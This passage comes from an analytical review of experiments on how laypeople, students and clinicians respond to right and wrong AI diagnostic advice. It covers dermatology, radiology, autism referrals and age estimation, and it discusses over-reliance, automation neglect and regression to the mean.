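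Laypeople were already right about 70% of the time, so right advice could raise their accuracy by at most about 30 points, while wrong advice could lower it by up to about 70. Their larger losses from wrong advice therefore don't show that they couldn't tell it from right advice. According to the accounting formula, people with no ability to judge the advice would break even when the AI was as accurate as they were, at about 70%. These participants broke even when the AI was only 61% accurate, which suggests that they were somewhat more willing to accept right advice than wrong advice.

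Another possible explanation is that the photographs the AI got wrong may also have been harder for people, who would then have had fewer right answers to lose on them. This would explain the whole difference only if laypeople were right on about 38% of the photographs the AI got wrong, compared with 76% of the rest. In the tutoring experiment by Chen and colleagues, people were right on a little under half of the items the AI got wrong, so 38% is low but possible. Laypeople probably had some ability to judge the advice, but these averages can't establish that.

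The AI mostly helped people recognise harmless moles. Accuracy on these rose by 11.1 points, while accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5, an increase well within chance. The advice could spare people worry and an unnecessary appointment, but there is little sign that it made them better at finding cancer.

### Why written reasons had more influence

Compared with the bare prediction, the language-model reasons increased both the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice by roughly half, but the break-even accuracy hardly changed. The reasons seem to have made people follow the AI more often without making them much better at judging when to follow it. If people reacted the same way, the reasons would produce a better average result than the bare prediction whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

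The statistical evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. Compared with the prediction alone, neither the larger gain nor the larger loss with language-model reasons was clearly distinguishable from chance. The gap between the two was statistically significant, meaning that people's accuracy depended more on whether the AI was right when they saw those reasons.

Three dermatologists had rated each explanation for how accurately it described the image and how much it could support a diagnosis. When the AI was right, a poorly rated written explanation still raised accuracy by about 9 points more than poorly rated similar photographs did, and by 11 to 12 points more than a poorly rated heat map. People apparently found written explanations convincing even when a specialist wouldn't have. When the AI was wrong, a highly rated written explanation reduced accuracy by 12 points more than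 a highly rated heat map. These are three of eight such comparisons, so each deserves some caution.

Xu and colleagues suggest that written reasons persuade because they take so little effort to interpret. A heat map leaves the viewer to decide what the highlighted area means, whereas a sentence about an irregular border connects a visible feature to a conclusion. Reading that a border is irregular may also make an ambiguous edge look irregular. GPT-4V rarely invented features, but it often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to make out in the photograph.

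A novice who checks such reasons against the photograph may well find them confirmed, as with the asymmetrical mole. When the AI was wrong, the written reasons also made participants' confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy.

### Did the physicians catch the AI's errors?

Zewe writes that clinicians "caught AI errors", and Xu and colleagues describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall". The 153 physicians could enter up to three diagnoses for each photograph. The AI was right on about 79% of the cases. With its help, the accuracy of physicians' first diagnosis rose 21.5 points, from 11.5% to about 33%, and the share of cases in which any of their diagnoses was right rose from 16.1% to about 60%. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points, whichever type of explanation they saw.

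However, physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so they had very little accuracy to lose. Laypeople with language-model reasons lost about 30% of the right answers they would otherwise have given (21.1 of 69.7 points). If physicians had lost the same share, their accuracy would have fallen from 11.5% to about 8%, assuming their usual accuracy held on the cases the AI got wrong. The 153 physicians saw roughly 380 wrong predictions, so this drop would have amounted to about 13 answers, or about three for each type of explanation. Physicians could therefore have been as easy to mislead as laypeople without the experiment detecting it.

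The free-text format hides even more over-reliance. Suppose a patient has Lyme disease, the physician's first guess is psoriasis, and the AI wrongly suggests pityriasis rosea. A physician who switches to the AI's answer has followed wrong advice, but accuracy doesn't change because the first guess was also wrong. This can't happen in the mole task, where anyone who disagrees with a wrong prediction must be right. The physicians' first diagnosis was wrong nearly nine times out of ten, so most of their over-reliance would have had no effect on their accuracy. To measure over-reliance, researchers would need to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

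Xu's explanation, that experts check the AI against what they already know, is plausible for diseases a clinician knows well but less convincing for a task in which the physicians' own first diagnosis was usually wrong. Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which the gap between physicians' accuracy on light and dark skin widened when they used an AI that was right only 47% of the time. They take this as a sign that physicians may adopt more errors from a less accurate AI, especially in harder cases.

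Zewe also reports that physicians did best with the prediction alone. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points in that version, compared with 17.7 points with language-model reasons. But the 95% confidence interval for the 8.1-point difference runs from 20.7 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4.4 points in favour of the reasons, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. The reasons seemed to help physicians judge their own answers, since the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with them and 0.08 without any AI.

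### Medical students on the same task

The comparison with the 320 medical students is more informative, because they did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues report that the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. After adjusting for other differences, the share of participants labelled "deferential" was 6.7 percentage points higher among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). Less expertise in skin disease was associated with a further difference of about the same size.

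The label is even less reliable here than for laypeople. A physician with average unaided accuracy who ignored the AI would still get the label about three-quarters of the time, and a student who knew less dermatology would get it more often. Adjusting for expertise in skin disease reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

Columbia DBMI says the physicians' resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". A difference of about 7 points between two groups, with an interval that nearly reaches zero, is weak support for such a strong claim. The students' behaviour could mean that experience offers some protection, but it could also mean that physicians are less willing to follow any advice.

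### Seeing the AI's answer first

In half of the conditions, participants saw the AI's prediction before giving their first answer. By the end, everyone had seen the same information, and the order made no detectable difference to final accuracy. Accuracy differed between the two orders by half a point for laypeople and 2 points for physicians.

Xu and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI first makes people more likely to defer to it. Among laypeople, the share labelled deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, but the increase wasn't statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, when the AI's advice came with reasons from a language model. Xu told Columbia DBMI that deference was particularly strong in that group.

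With 153 physicians in eight conditions, though, each condition had only about 19 people, so 19 percentage points corresponds to fewer than four of them. The results for both groups lend some support to the reasonable idea that an early suggestion anchors people's judgment. But they don't show that experienced physicians lose their protection when the AI's advice comes first, especially since it is unclear how much protection they had.

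### Readers with different amounts of experience

Three other experiments gave the same cases to medical staff with more and less experience, which avoids the problem of comparing laypeople with doctors on different tasks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested radiologists looking for bulging arteries in brain scans. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), students and qualified radiographers looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read children's medical records and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation.

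| Experiment | Less experienced | More experienced | Unaided judgments | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | 3 residents with 6–12 months of neuroradiology | 3 board-certified radiologists and 3 board-certified neuroradiologists | Same scans, at least four weeks apart | Real commercial product |
| Rainey and colleagues | 54 students | 40 qualified radiographers | Same X-rays, just before the advice | Real research model |
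| Leroy and colleagues | 10 clinicians still in training | 11 fully trained clinicians | Different cases | Real research tool, with wrong suggestions deliberately included |

Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists reading screening mammograms tended to favour an AI's suggestions even when they were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when AI suggestions were wrong. But Sánchez adds that the evidence for this harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which don't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

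#### Aneurysms

Kim and colleagues used 20 scans, ten of which contained at least one false alarm from the AI. Before the readers started, the researchers showed them five examples in which the AI was right, partly to build trust. They also told readers to look at the AI's findings before examining each scan.

For each artery, readers chose one of four ratings from "certainly not present" to "certainly present". The false alarms affected the residents most. Without AI, they chose "certainly not present" in 19 of 30 judgments about the places where the AI had raised a false alarm, but with AI they did so in only 7. For the general radiologists the number fell from 18 to 14, and for the neuroradiologists it stayed at 19. The residents also recommended follow-up MRI scans for these places 21 times with AI, up from 9 without it.

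These figures overstate how much the residents were misled, because a reader who moves from "certainly not present" to "likely not present" is less sure but still right. A better measure is specificity, the share of patients without an aneurysm whom readers correctly cleared. It fell from 81% to 66% among residents, a drop that could be due to chance in such a small sample. It rose slightly in the other two groups.

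The residents also gained by far the most from the AI's correct findings. The three residents each looked for 12 aneurysms, and together they made about 25 of the 36 possible detections (69%) without AI and all 36 with it. The more experienced readers had already found 94% to 97% on their own, so they had almost no room to improve.

The study by Kim and colleagues is the clearest example of novices gaining more from right advice and losing more from wrong advice, but it included only three residents, all at one hospital. It tested how readers responded to false alarms, but not whether they would notice an aneurysm that the AI had missed. Many readers assumed that the commercial software was designed to miss very little and weren't very concerned about missed aneurysms.

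Some participants may also have recommended follow-up on AI findings they doubted. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to do so for legal reasons. A resident with less authority might feel this pressure more strongly, so part of the apparent effect of knowledge could be due to rank.

#### X-rays

Rainey and colleagues deliberately used a poor AI. It had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the experiment. (The paper's overall averages suggest it was right on 13, which makes little difference here.) Each participant judged three examinations, first alone, then with a heat map, and finally with the AI's verdict and its confidence.

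| Group | AI right: before → after | AI wrong: before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 44.3% → 57.3% | 59.0% → 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% → 65.2% | 68.6% → 64.3% |

Wrong advice lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points, more than twice the 4.3 points radiographers lost. But students didn't gain more from right advice, even though they had more errors to correct. Their accuracy rose by 13.0 points and the radiographers' by 14.7.

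Without help, both groups were more accurate on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right. This gave them an unusually good chance of correcting the AI, and the radiographers seem to have taken more advantage of it. In the tutoring experiment, by contrast, people and the AI tended to fail on the same items.

Students said that the AI's verdict had changed their minds 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for radiographers, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The extra changes didn't bring students extra accuracy, which suggests that radiographers were better at choosing when to change their minds. On examinations that contained an abnormality, radiographers' accuracy rose by 16.4 points after all the AI feedback, while students' fell by 3.4.

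Still, the accuracy figures are very uncertain. After seeing the AI's verdict, radiographers made only 39 decisions on examinations that the AI got wrong, so a loss of 4.3 points corresponds to fewer than two decisions. Students made 53 such decisions. No difference in accuracy between the two groups was statistically significant. The conditions were also unlike those in a hospital, since about 43% of participants looked at the X-rays on a mobile phone and only three people used a diagnostic display.

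#### Autism referrals

Leroy and colleagues report the largest difference. Their software highlights behaviours in a child's medical record that match the official criteria for autism, and suggests a decision based on how many it finds. When the suggestion was wrong, fully trained clinicians still made the right decision 66.7% of the time, while trainees never did. When the suggestion was right, fully trained clinicians made the right decision 56.3% of the time and trainees 68.8%.

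But the comparison under wrong advice includes only ten decisions. The trained clinicians were right in four out of six and the trainees in none out of four. If training made no difference, there would still be a 7% chance that all four right decisions came from the trained clinicians. One right answer from a trainee would have raised the trainees' accuracy from 0% to 25%.

Leroy and colleagues report a statistically significant interaction, meaning that the effect of wrong advice differed between the groups by more than chance would easily explain. The test also includes the 32 decisions made with right advice, where the trainees did somewhat better than the trained clinicians.

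Another problem is that in one of the two cases where the software was wrong, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating the correct answer, that the child had autism. With the software, two of the four trained clinicians and neither of the two trainees got this case right. Without it, three of the four trainees and neither of the two trained clinicians did. The trainees' results are consistent with the wrong suggestion having misled them, but with numbers this small, a single unusually careful reader could change the pattern considerably.

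The software didn't improve accuracy overall either. Trainees were right 55% of the time with it and 65% without it, and trained clinicians were right 59% of the time with it and 68% without it. Neither difference was reliable. The experiment included a higher proportion of wrong suggestions than the software would normally make, to see how clinicians dealt with them.

### How much protection does experience give?

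In all of these comparisons, wrong advice affected the less experienced group more. This consistency would be surprising if experience offered no protection at all. The raw losses may also understate this protection, because experienced people are usually right more often and so have more right answers to lose. In the radiography experiment, the students gave up about 16% of the right answers they had started with on the examinations that the AI got wrong. If the radiographers had given up the same share, they would have lost about 11 points instead of 4.3.

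The size of the protection is much less certain. In the radiography experiment, experience cut the loss by a little more than half. In the aneurysm experiment, the false alarms had no visible effect on the neuroradiologists. But the first estimate is based on a few dozen decisions and the second on three people, so the protection could be much smaller or larger. Both experiments also compare people at opposite ends of a career, who differ in age, confidence and professional status as well as knowledge. Leroy and colleagues cite a study of wound diagnosis in which certified training and experience as a physician reduced agreement with wrong AI advice but didn't eliminate it.

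This protection raises overall accuracy more when the AI is wrong more often. In the radiography experiment, the radiographers lost 5.3 points less than the students on examinations that the AI got wrong. With an AI that is right 57% of the time, this adds 2.3 points to their overall accuracy relative to the students'. With one that is right 90% of the time, it adds only about half a point. If wrong advice had had no effect on the laypeople who read language-model reasons, their overall accuracy would have been 3.5 points higher. With an AI that was right 95% of the time and the same reactions to its advice, removing the effect of wrong advice would add about one point. However, average accuracy doesn't measure how serious the errors are, and one missed melanoma may matter more than several unnecessary appointments.

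The evidence that novices gain more from right advice is mixed. The residents gained far more than the neuroradiologists, who had very few aneurysms left to find. But the radiography students gained slightly less than the radiographers, even though they had more errors to correct. Having more room to improve evidently isn't enough if people don't change their wrong answers.

It is also unclear whether experience makes people better at judging advice or only more reluctant to follow it. Reluctance should reduce both the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice. The radiographers changed their minds less often than the students and still gained as much from right advice, which points to better judgment. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study relied on the AI less than the students did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, which looks more like reluctance.

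## Do experts reject correct advice, and what does it cost them?

Experts' reluctance to follow an AI does the most harm when the AI is more accurate than they are. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. On average, the predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate.

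### Radiologists with a more accurate AI

The radiologists always saw the patient's X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's predictions, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). For each possible abnormality, the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad groups of abnormalities, which are cloudy areas in the lungs and problems with the heart and the centre of the chest.

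Most of the radiologists (159) read X-rays from 60 patients each, 15 with each combination of information. Another 33 read X-rays from 60 patients under all four combinations, with readings of the same patient at least two weeks apart. The remaining 35 read X-rays from 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. In the last two groups, the researchers could compare how the same person read the same X-ray with and without advice.

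The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 research model trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It gave a probability for each abnormality, without reasons, and didn't use the clinical history. The radiologists knew this and looked at 50 examples of its output before they started. Only 16% of those who answered a survey at the end thought the AI was inaccurate, so open distrust probably isn't the main explanation for the results.

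Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists, who saw both the X-ray and the patient's history. A radiologist who noticed something the panel missed would count as wrong. The results held up under several other standards, though all of them also relied on radiologists' opinions.

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but they came no closer to the panel's diagnosis. The clinical history did bring them about 4% closer.

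The AI's predictions had no average effect because gains and losses cancelled out. They improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues also report that the AI helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident that an abnormality was absent. This result is harder to interpret because someone who gives a very low probability on one reading will tend to give a slightly higher one on another, with or without AI. If the abnormality is absent, the higher figure is less accurate.

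### Two mistakes in combining evidence

To work out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who updates their beliefs correctly, using Bayes' rule. This person multiplies the odds they would give before seeing new evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the abnormality is present than if it is absent. Someone who follows the rule and knows the correct ratios can't expect to lose accuracy from extra information, because they give useless evidence a ratio of 1 and keep their original odds.

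Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The AI gives a high prediction that, given everything the radiologist has already noticed, is 16 times more probable if the patient has pneumonia than if they don't. The odds should rise to 0.25 × 16 = 4, a probability of 80%. If the radiologist gives the AI only a quarter of its proper weight, the ratio is raised to the power of one quarter, which turns 16 into 2. The odds then rise only to 0.5, a probability of 33%, and the radiologist still thinks pneumonia is unlikely.

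Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, and it resembles the egocentric discounting that Yaniv found with human advice. A radiologist who makes only this mistake adjusts their assessment in the right direction but not far enough. They gain less from the AI than they should, but it never makes their decisions worse. Automation neglect therefore can't explain why uncertain predictions did harm.

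One mistake that can explain this is treating the AI's prediction as independent of one's own reading, even though both are based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality (odds of 1 to 9) and the AI gives this patient a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3), which triples the odds. A radiologist who has noticed a faint shadow already puts the probability at 40% (odds of 2 to 3). If she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she triples her odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. But if the prediction is based only on the same shadow, it adds no information and she should stay at 40%. If the AI usually gives a much higher probability for shadows like this one, its 25% is evidence against an abnormality, and she should go below 40%.

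By comparing readings of the same patients with and without AI, the researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. The model that fitted best was approximately

odds after seeing the AI = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI's likelihood ratio)^0.26

where the likelihood ratio takes no account of overlap with the radiologist's own reading. If the two sources were independent, both exponents should be 1. The radiologists thus gave their own reading nearly full weight and the AI's evidence about a quarter, and they seem to have ignored the overlap.

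The 0.26 could exaggerate the neglect, because giving overlapping evidence less weight is a crude way to avoid counting it twice. But in two other models that allowed for the overlap, the weight on the AI was still well below 1, at 0.25 and 0.53, though these models fitted the data less well.

The two mistakes partly offset each other. In the shadow example, a radiologist who gives the AI a quarter of its weight ends up at 47% instead of 67%, much closer to the correct 40%. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them about the overlap, could therefore make them less accurate on uncertain cases.

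The table groups the readings by how far, and in which direction, someone who ignores the overlap would move compared with someone who updates correctly. The error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict.

| Result of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Actual change in error with AI | Change with correct updating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
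| Moves the right way, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Moves the right way, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

Weighted by their shares, the actual changes add up to almost zero. Correct updating would have reduced the average error of about 22 points by about 7.7 points. By this measure, the radiologists missed an improvement of about a third by using the AI poorly. This is probably an overestimate, because the benchmark can also correct for radiologists whose probabilities are habitually too high or too low.

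Agarwal and colleagues then calculated how best to divide the work between radiologists and the AI. If radiologists updated correctly on the AI's prediction, it would often make sense to show it to them. Because they didn't, it was usually better to leave a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hadn't seen the prediction.

All 227 participants were professionals, so the experiment shows that experts can use good advice badly, but it doesn't show that they use it worse than novices would. The radiologists also varied considerably, and 48% of them improved with AI. A later analysis of the same data found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who benefited.

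### Tutors with training but no extra skill

The tutoring experiment by Chen and colleagues compares two groups on the same task. The AI was right on 80% of the items, and in the simplest version of the experiment, participants saw only the AI's label, without an explanation.

| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, AI label | Online recruits, no AI | Online recruits, AI label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
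| Accuracy on all items | 69.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 74.2% |
| Errors on items the AI got right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 13.4% |
| Errors on items the AI got wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 53.6% | 75.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that experienced tutors often override correct advice and so miss its benefits. Seeing a correct AI label reduced the tutors' errors by 4.5 points and the recruits' by 8.9. But wrong labels also harmed the tutors less, adding 14.4 points to their errors and 21.9 to the recruits'. Overall, the tutors gained 0.7 points and the recruits 2.8.

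This difference in gains could easily be due to chance, because the interaction test of whether AI assistance helped one group more than the other was far from significant (p = 0.34). The researchers instead based their conclusion on comparing the two groups when both had AI. The recruits were more accurate in several of those comparisons, but that alone doesn't show that they responded to the AI differently.

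Even if the difference is real, it is weak evidence about the effect of prior domain knowledge, because the tutors had experience but were no more skilled. They were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39.

The net changes suggest that the tutors followed the AI less than the recruits did, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at choosing when to follow it. When the AI was right, its label removed about 18% of the tutors' errors and 40% of the recruits'. When it was wrong, the tutors lost about 30% of their right answers and the recruits 47%. Such reluctance helps only when the AI is poor. If both groups kept reacting this way, the tutors would gain more, or lose less, from the advice than the recruits only if the AI were right less than about 63% of the time.

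### How physicians respond to contradiction

Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, looked at how this reluctance arises. They asked participants to think aloud while deciding from a lung scan whether a patient had COPD, a chronic lung disease. The participants were 68 novices (medical students or doctors with up to a year of clinical experience) and 12 radiologists with an average of about nine years. Each diagnosed one patient without advice, one with right advice and one with wrong advice. The researchers had made up the advice but told participants it came from an AI that was right 90% of the time. In the cases with advice, the scan and a table of measurements always pointed to the correct diagnosis.

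In the main experiment, with 47 of the novices, accuracy was 77% without advice, 90% with right advice and 55% with wrong advice. In the recordings, right advice contradicted a novice's wrong first impression eight times, and wrong advice contradicted a right one 36 times. Assuming novices kept their answer when the AI agreed with them, they switched in four of the eight cases and 12 of the 36.

Some physicians settled a disagreement with the AI without looking at the scan again, siding with whichever they trusted more, themselves or the system. Others went back to the data but looked only for evidence that supported one side. One novice rejected wrong advice because she thought a single odd measurement had misled the AI. Her diagnosis was right, but there was nothing wrong with the measurement, and she could have explained away correct advice in the same way. Another had seen clear signs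 of COPD but settled on emphysema, a milder diagnosis that he could reconcile with the AI's wrong answer. Physicians who questioned both their own reasoning and the AI's were the most likely to handle right and wrong advice well.

The experienced radiologists dismissed correct advice that contradicted them more often than the novices did. When the contradicting advice was wrong, they examined the data more thoroughly than the novices but were also more likely to look for a diagnosis that fitted the AI's answer. Jussupow and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups, whether the advice was right or wrong, but with only 12 experienced radiologists they could have detected only a very large difference. The study is therefore better evidence of how experts come to reject correct advice than of how often they reject it.

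The timing of the advice may also matter. Physicians dismissed the AI much more often when they saw its advice after studying the scan and the measurements. Asking people to form their own opinion first might make them less likely to defer to the AI, but it could also lead them to rely on it too little.

### When experts are right to override the AI

An expert may reject advice because they have information that the AI lacks. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray could be pus from pneumonia or blood from a tumour, and a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely. CheXpert had no access to this kind of information. Agarwal and colleagues found that, among patients with similar AI predictions, radiologists gave higher probabilities when the abnormality was present. The radiologists' readings therefore contained evidence that the AI had missed. An ideal combination of the two would have been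 more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, while the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that experts caught errors while making real decisions. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool that gave calls to its child-welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20. Staff used the score to help decide whether to investigate a family, and they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate calls the tool flagged as the highest risk. The county later discovered that the tool had received incorrect data because of a technical fault, so some calls had been given the wrong score. The researchers could therefore compare the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen.

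Staff investigated 66% of all flagged calls, but only 57% of those that the tool had flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. After visiting the families, social workers accepted for services more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

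The staff paid some attention to the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the calls that deserved a flag, up from 58% of similar calls before. But scores that were too high clearly affected their decisions only in the top range.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff were able to correct the scores partly because they could still see the correct data in the family's records. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the researchers ask whether people who start the job with it would do as well. People can catch faulty data by checking the original source, but when an AI misreads an X-ray, the radiologist may have only the same image and the patient's history to check.

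The study has no comparison with less knowledgeable staff, so it can't show how much expertise helped. A corrected score is also only a prediction, and it may be wrong about a particular child even when the tool has the right data.

### Separating justified from costly rejection

To judge whether experts reject too much advice, researchers need to know how often they are right when they disagree with the advice and keep their own answer. In the invented example from the first section, the expert with the 80% AI rejects its advice on 24 questions in 100 and is right on 14.4 of them. Since 60% of the rejections are justified, the expert does better than if they had accepted the advice on all 24. On the other 9.6, accepting the advice would have given them the right answer.

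A reasonable rejection can also turn out to be wrong. An expert who has good reason to think the AI is 70% likely to be mistaken should reject its advice, but will be wrong 30% of the time. To judge whether a rejection was reasonable, researchers need to know what information the expert had. They can vary this information at random, as Agarwal and colleagues did with the clinical history. If experts reject advice because of what they know about the patient, their rejections should be more accurate when they have the history. Agarwal and colleagues published a less direct comparison, in which they found no sign that the history changed the effect of AI advice on accuracy.

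The fault in Allegheny County suggests another test, using past cases with known outcomes. Researchers could show some participants the AI's real prediction for a case and others an altered one. Participants who can catch errors would reject the altered predictions more often than the real ones, while those who simply resist advice would reject both equally often. Giving the same cases to novices and experts would show whether knowledge helps people catch errors or only makes them reject more advice.

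To tell whether experts rejected correct advice, researchers need to know the correct answer whatever the experts decided. De-Arteaga and colleagues could see whether a family needed services only if staff had chosen to investigate, so they couldn't use that measure to check the calls that staff had turned away.

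## Do the least accurate people reliably gain the most?

Most of the experiments so far sorted people by profession or training. Researchers can also sort people by their accuracy without AI advice and check whether the least accurate gain the most, as the accounting formula suggests they should. But this comparison is easy to get wrong, because chance alone can make low scorers seem to improve.

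### Why low scorers seem to improve

Suppose 100 people each have a 70% chance of getting any question right. They answer ten questions alone. About 15 of them will get five or fewer right through bad luck, and about 15 will get nine or ten right through good luck. All 100 then answer ten more questions with AI advice, which everyone ignores.

| First score | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with ignored advice | Apparent gain |
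| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or fewer | 46% | 70% | +24 |
| 9 or 10 | 92% | 70% | −22 |

The lowest scorers seem to have gained 24 points and the highest scorers to have lost 22, although the advice did nothing. This is regression to the mean. People with an extreme score usually had some good or bad luck, which doesn't carry over to the next test. The effect is usually smaller than in this example because real people differ in skill, but it is present whenever the same answers are used to measure both a person's starting point and their improvement.

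*Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (2026) compared stories that children wrote with and without a generative AI system. Children whose unaided stories were in the top third scored 0.29 points lower on average with the AI. The AI may have held these children back, or some of them may have written an unusually good story the first time. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully rule out this second explanation, regression to the mean, without a separate earlier test.

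Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring skill on different cases from those used to measure the gain. In the example, they could sort people by their first ten answers, then compare their unaided accuracy on ten new questions with their accuracy on another ten with advice. Both groups would average 70% on both new sets, so the false gain would disappear. When cases are scarce, researchers can measure the gain on one case and skill on all the others, and repeat this for every case.

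Another option is to sort people by a characteristic they had before the study, as Bouacida and colleagues did with chess ratings. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) sorted people by education and still found that the less educated group improved more, though it measured performance on a written work task, not the accuracy of judgments. People who start out performing worse can therefore gain more for reasons other than luck.

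One such reason is the ceiling on improvement. Someone who is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points, while someone who is right 60% of the time can gain 40. Unlike regression to the mean, this produces real differences in how much people benefit. The accounting formula shows how large they should be, because it can be rewritten as

change in accuracy = ar − h[ar + (1 − a)w]

If everyone accepted right advice at the same rate r and wrong advice at the same rate w, each extra point of unaided accuracy would reduce the gain from advice by ar + (1 − a)w points, where a is the AI's accuracy. With a = 0.8, r = 0.5 and w = 0.3, the reduction is 0.46 points. Someone 10 points more accurate than a colleague would then gain 4.6 points less, even though both used the advice equally well. If the actual difference is smaller, the more accurate people are using the advice better than the less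 accurate people are.

### Radiologists whose gains were hard to predict

The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is a good test of whether the least accurate people reliably gain the most, because the radiologists read many X-rays both with and without AI. An analysis published in 2024 covered 140 of the radiologists and 15 tasks, from spotting a rib fracture to judging whether the X-ray was abnormal. It measured error as the average gap between the probability a radiologist gave and the expert panel's average probability.

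With AI, some radiologists' errors fell by as much as 1.4 points and others' rose by as much as 1.3. Their unaided errors mostly lay between 6 and 14 points. Years of experience didn't predict who benefited, nor did specialising in chest radiology or having used AI tools before. The researchers also combined all three to predict which half of the radiologists would gain more, but that half improved by 0.07 points and the other half by 0.09.

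The researchers then tested whether unaided error predicted improvement. When they used the same cases to measure both, each extra point of unaided error seemed to bring about 0.3 points of extra improvement, and the relationship was highly statistically significant. It was no longer distinguishable from zero when they used separate cases. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI generally remained more accurate with it.

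The quality of the AI's prediction on each case mattered much more. When the AI was within 20 points of the panel, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points on average. In the rare cases when it was more than 80 points off, their errors rose by about 17 points.

This means that a hospital couldn't have used these measures to pick out the radiologists who would benefit. Weaker radiologists may still have gained more than stronger ones. The estimate was in that direction, and the AI helped so little on average that any difference would have been hard to detect.

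### Knowing how often you are wrong

To measure individual differences more precisely, researchers need a simpler task and many more people. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024), later published in *Management Science*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues asked 732 online participants to estimate the probability that people in photographs were over 21. Each participant saw 160 faces. Half of the people in the photographs were 16 to 19 years old and half were 23 to 26.

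The researchers randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI's prediction on half of the photographs, while the other 239 never saw it. They measured everyone's skill on the 80 photographs without AI. On the other 80, they measured the benefit of AI by comparing participants who had it with similarly skilled participants who didn't. Luck on the first set therefore couldn't create a false gain on the second.

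The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and participants knew it was better than the average person but worse than the best. Its advice raised average accuracy by 6.9 points, from 65.5% to about 72%. Even so, 68% of participants who had the AI would have done better by copying all its answers.

Less accurate participants gained more from the AI. The gain was 1.6 points smaller for each additional standard deviation of measured skill (roughly the difference between an average person and someone in the top sixth). Without AI, the same difference in skill went with about 4 points more accuracy on the second set of photographs, so access to the AI removed about 39% of the more skilled participants' advantage.

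That is close to what the accounting formula predicts if skill makes no difference to how people use advice. In their online appendix, Caplin and colleagues report accuracy separately for photographs the AI got right (about 76%) and those it got wrong. Right predictions removed about 45% of people's errors, and wrong ones turned about 33% of their right answers into errors. With these figures as approximate values for r and w, the formula predicts that AI should remove about 42% of the advantage. The less accurate participants therefore seem to have gained more mainly because they had more errors to correct, though the estimate is imprecise.

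#### The value of calibration

The other characteristic that mattered was calibration, or how closely a person's confidence matches the share of answers they get right. Someone who is 75% confident on average and right 75% of the time is well calibrated. Most participants were overconfident, with confidence exceeding accuracy by an average of 10.6 points.

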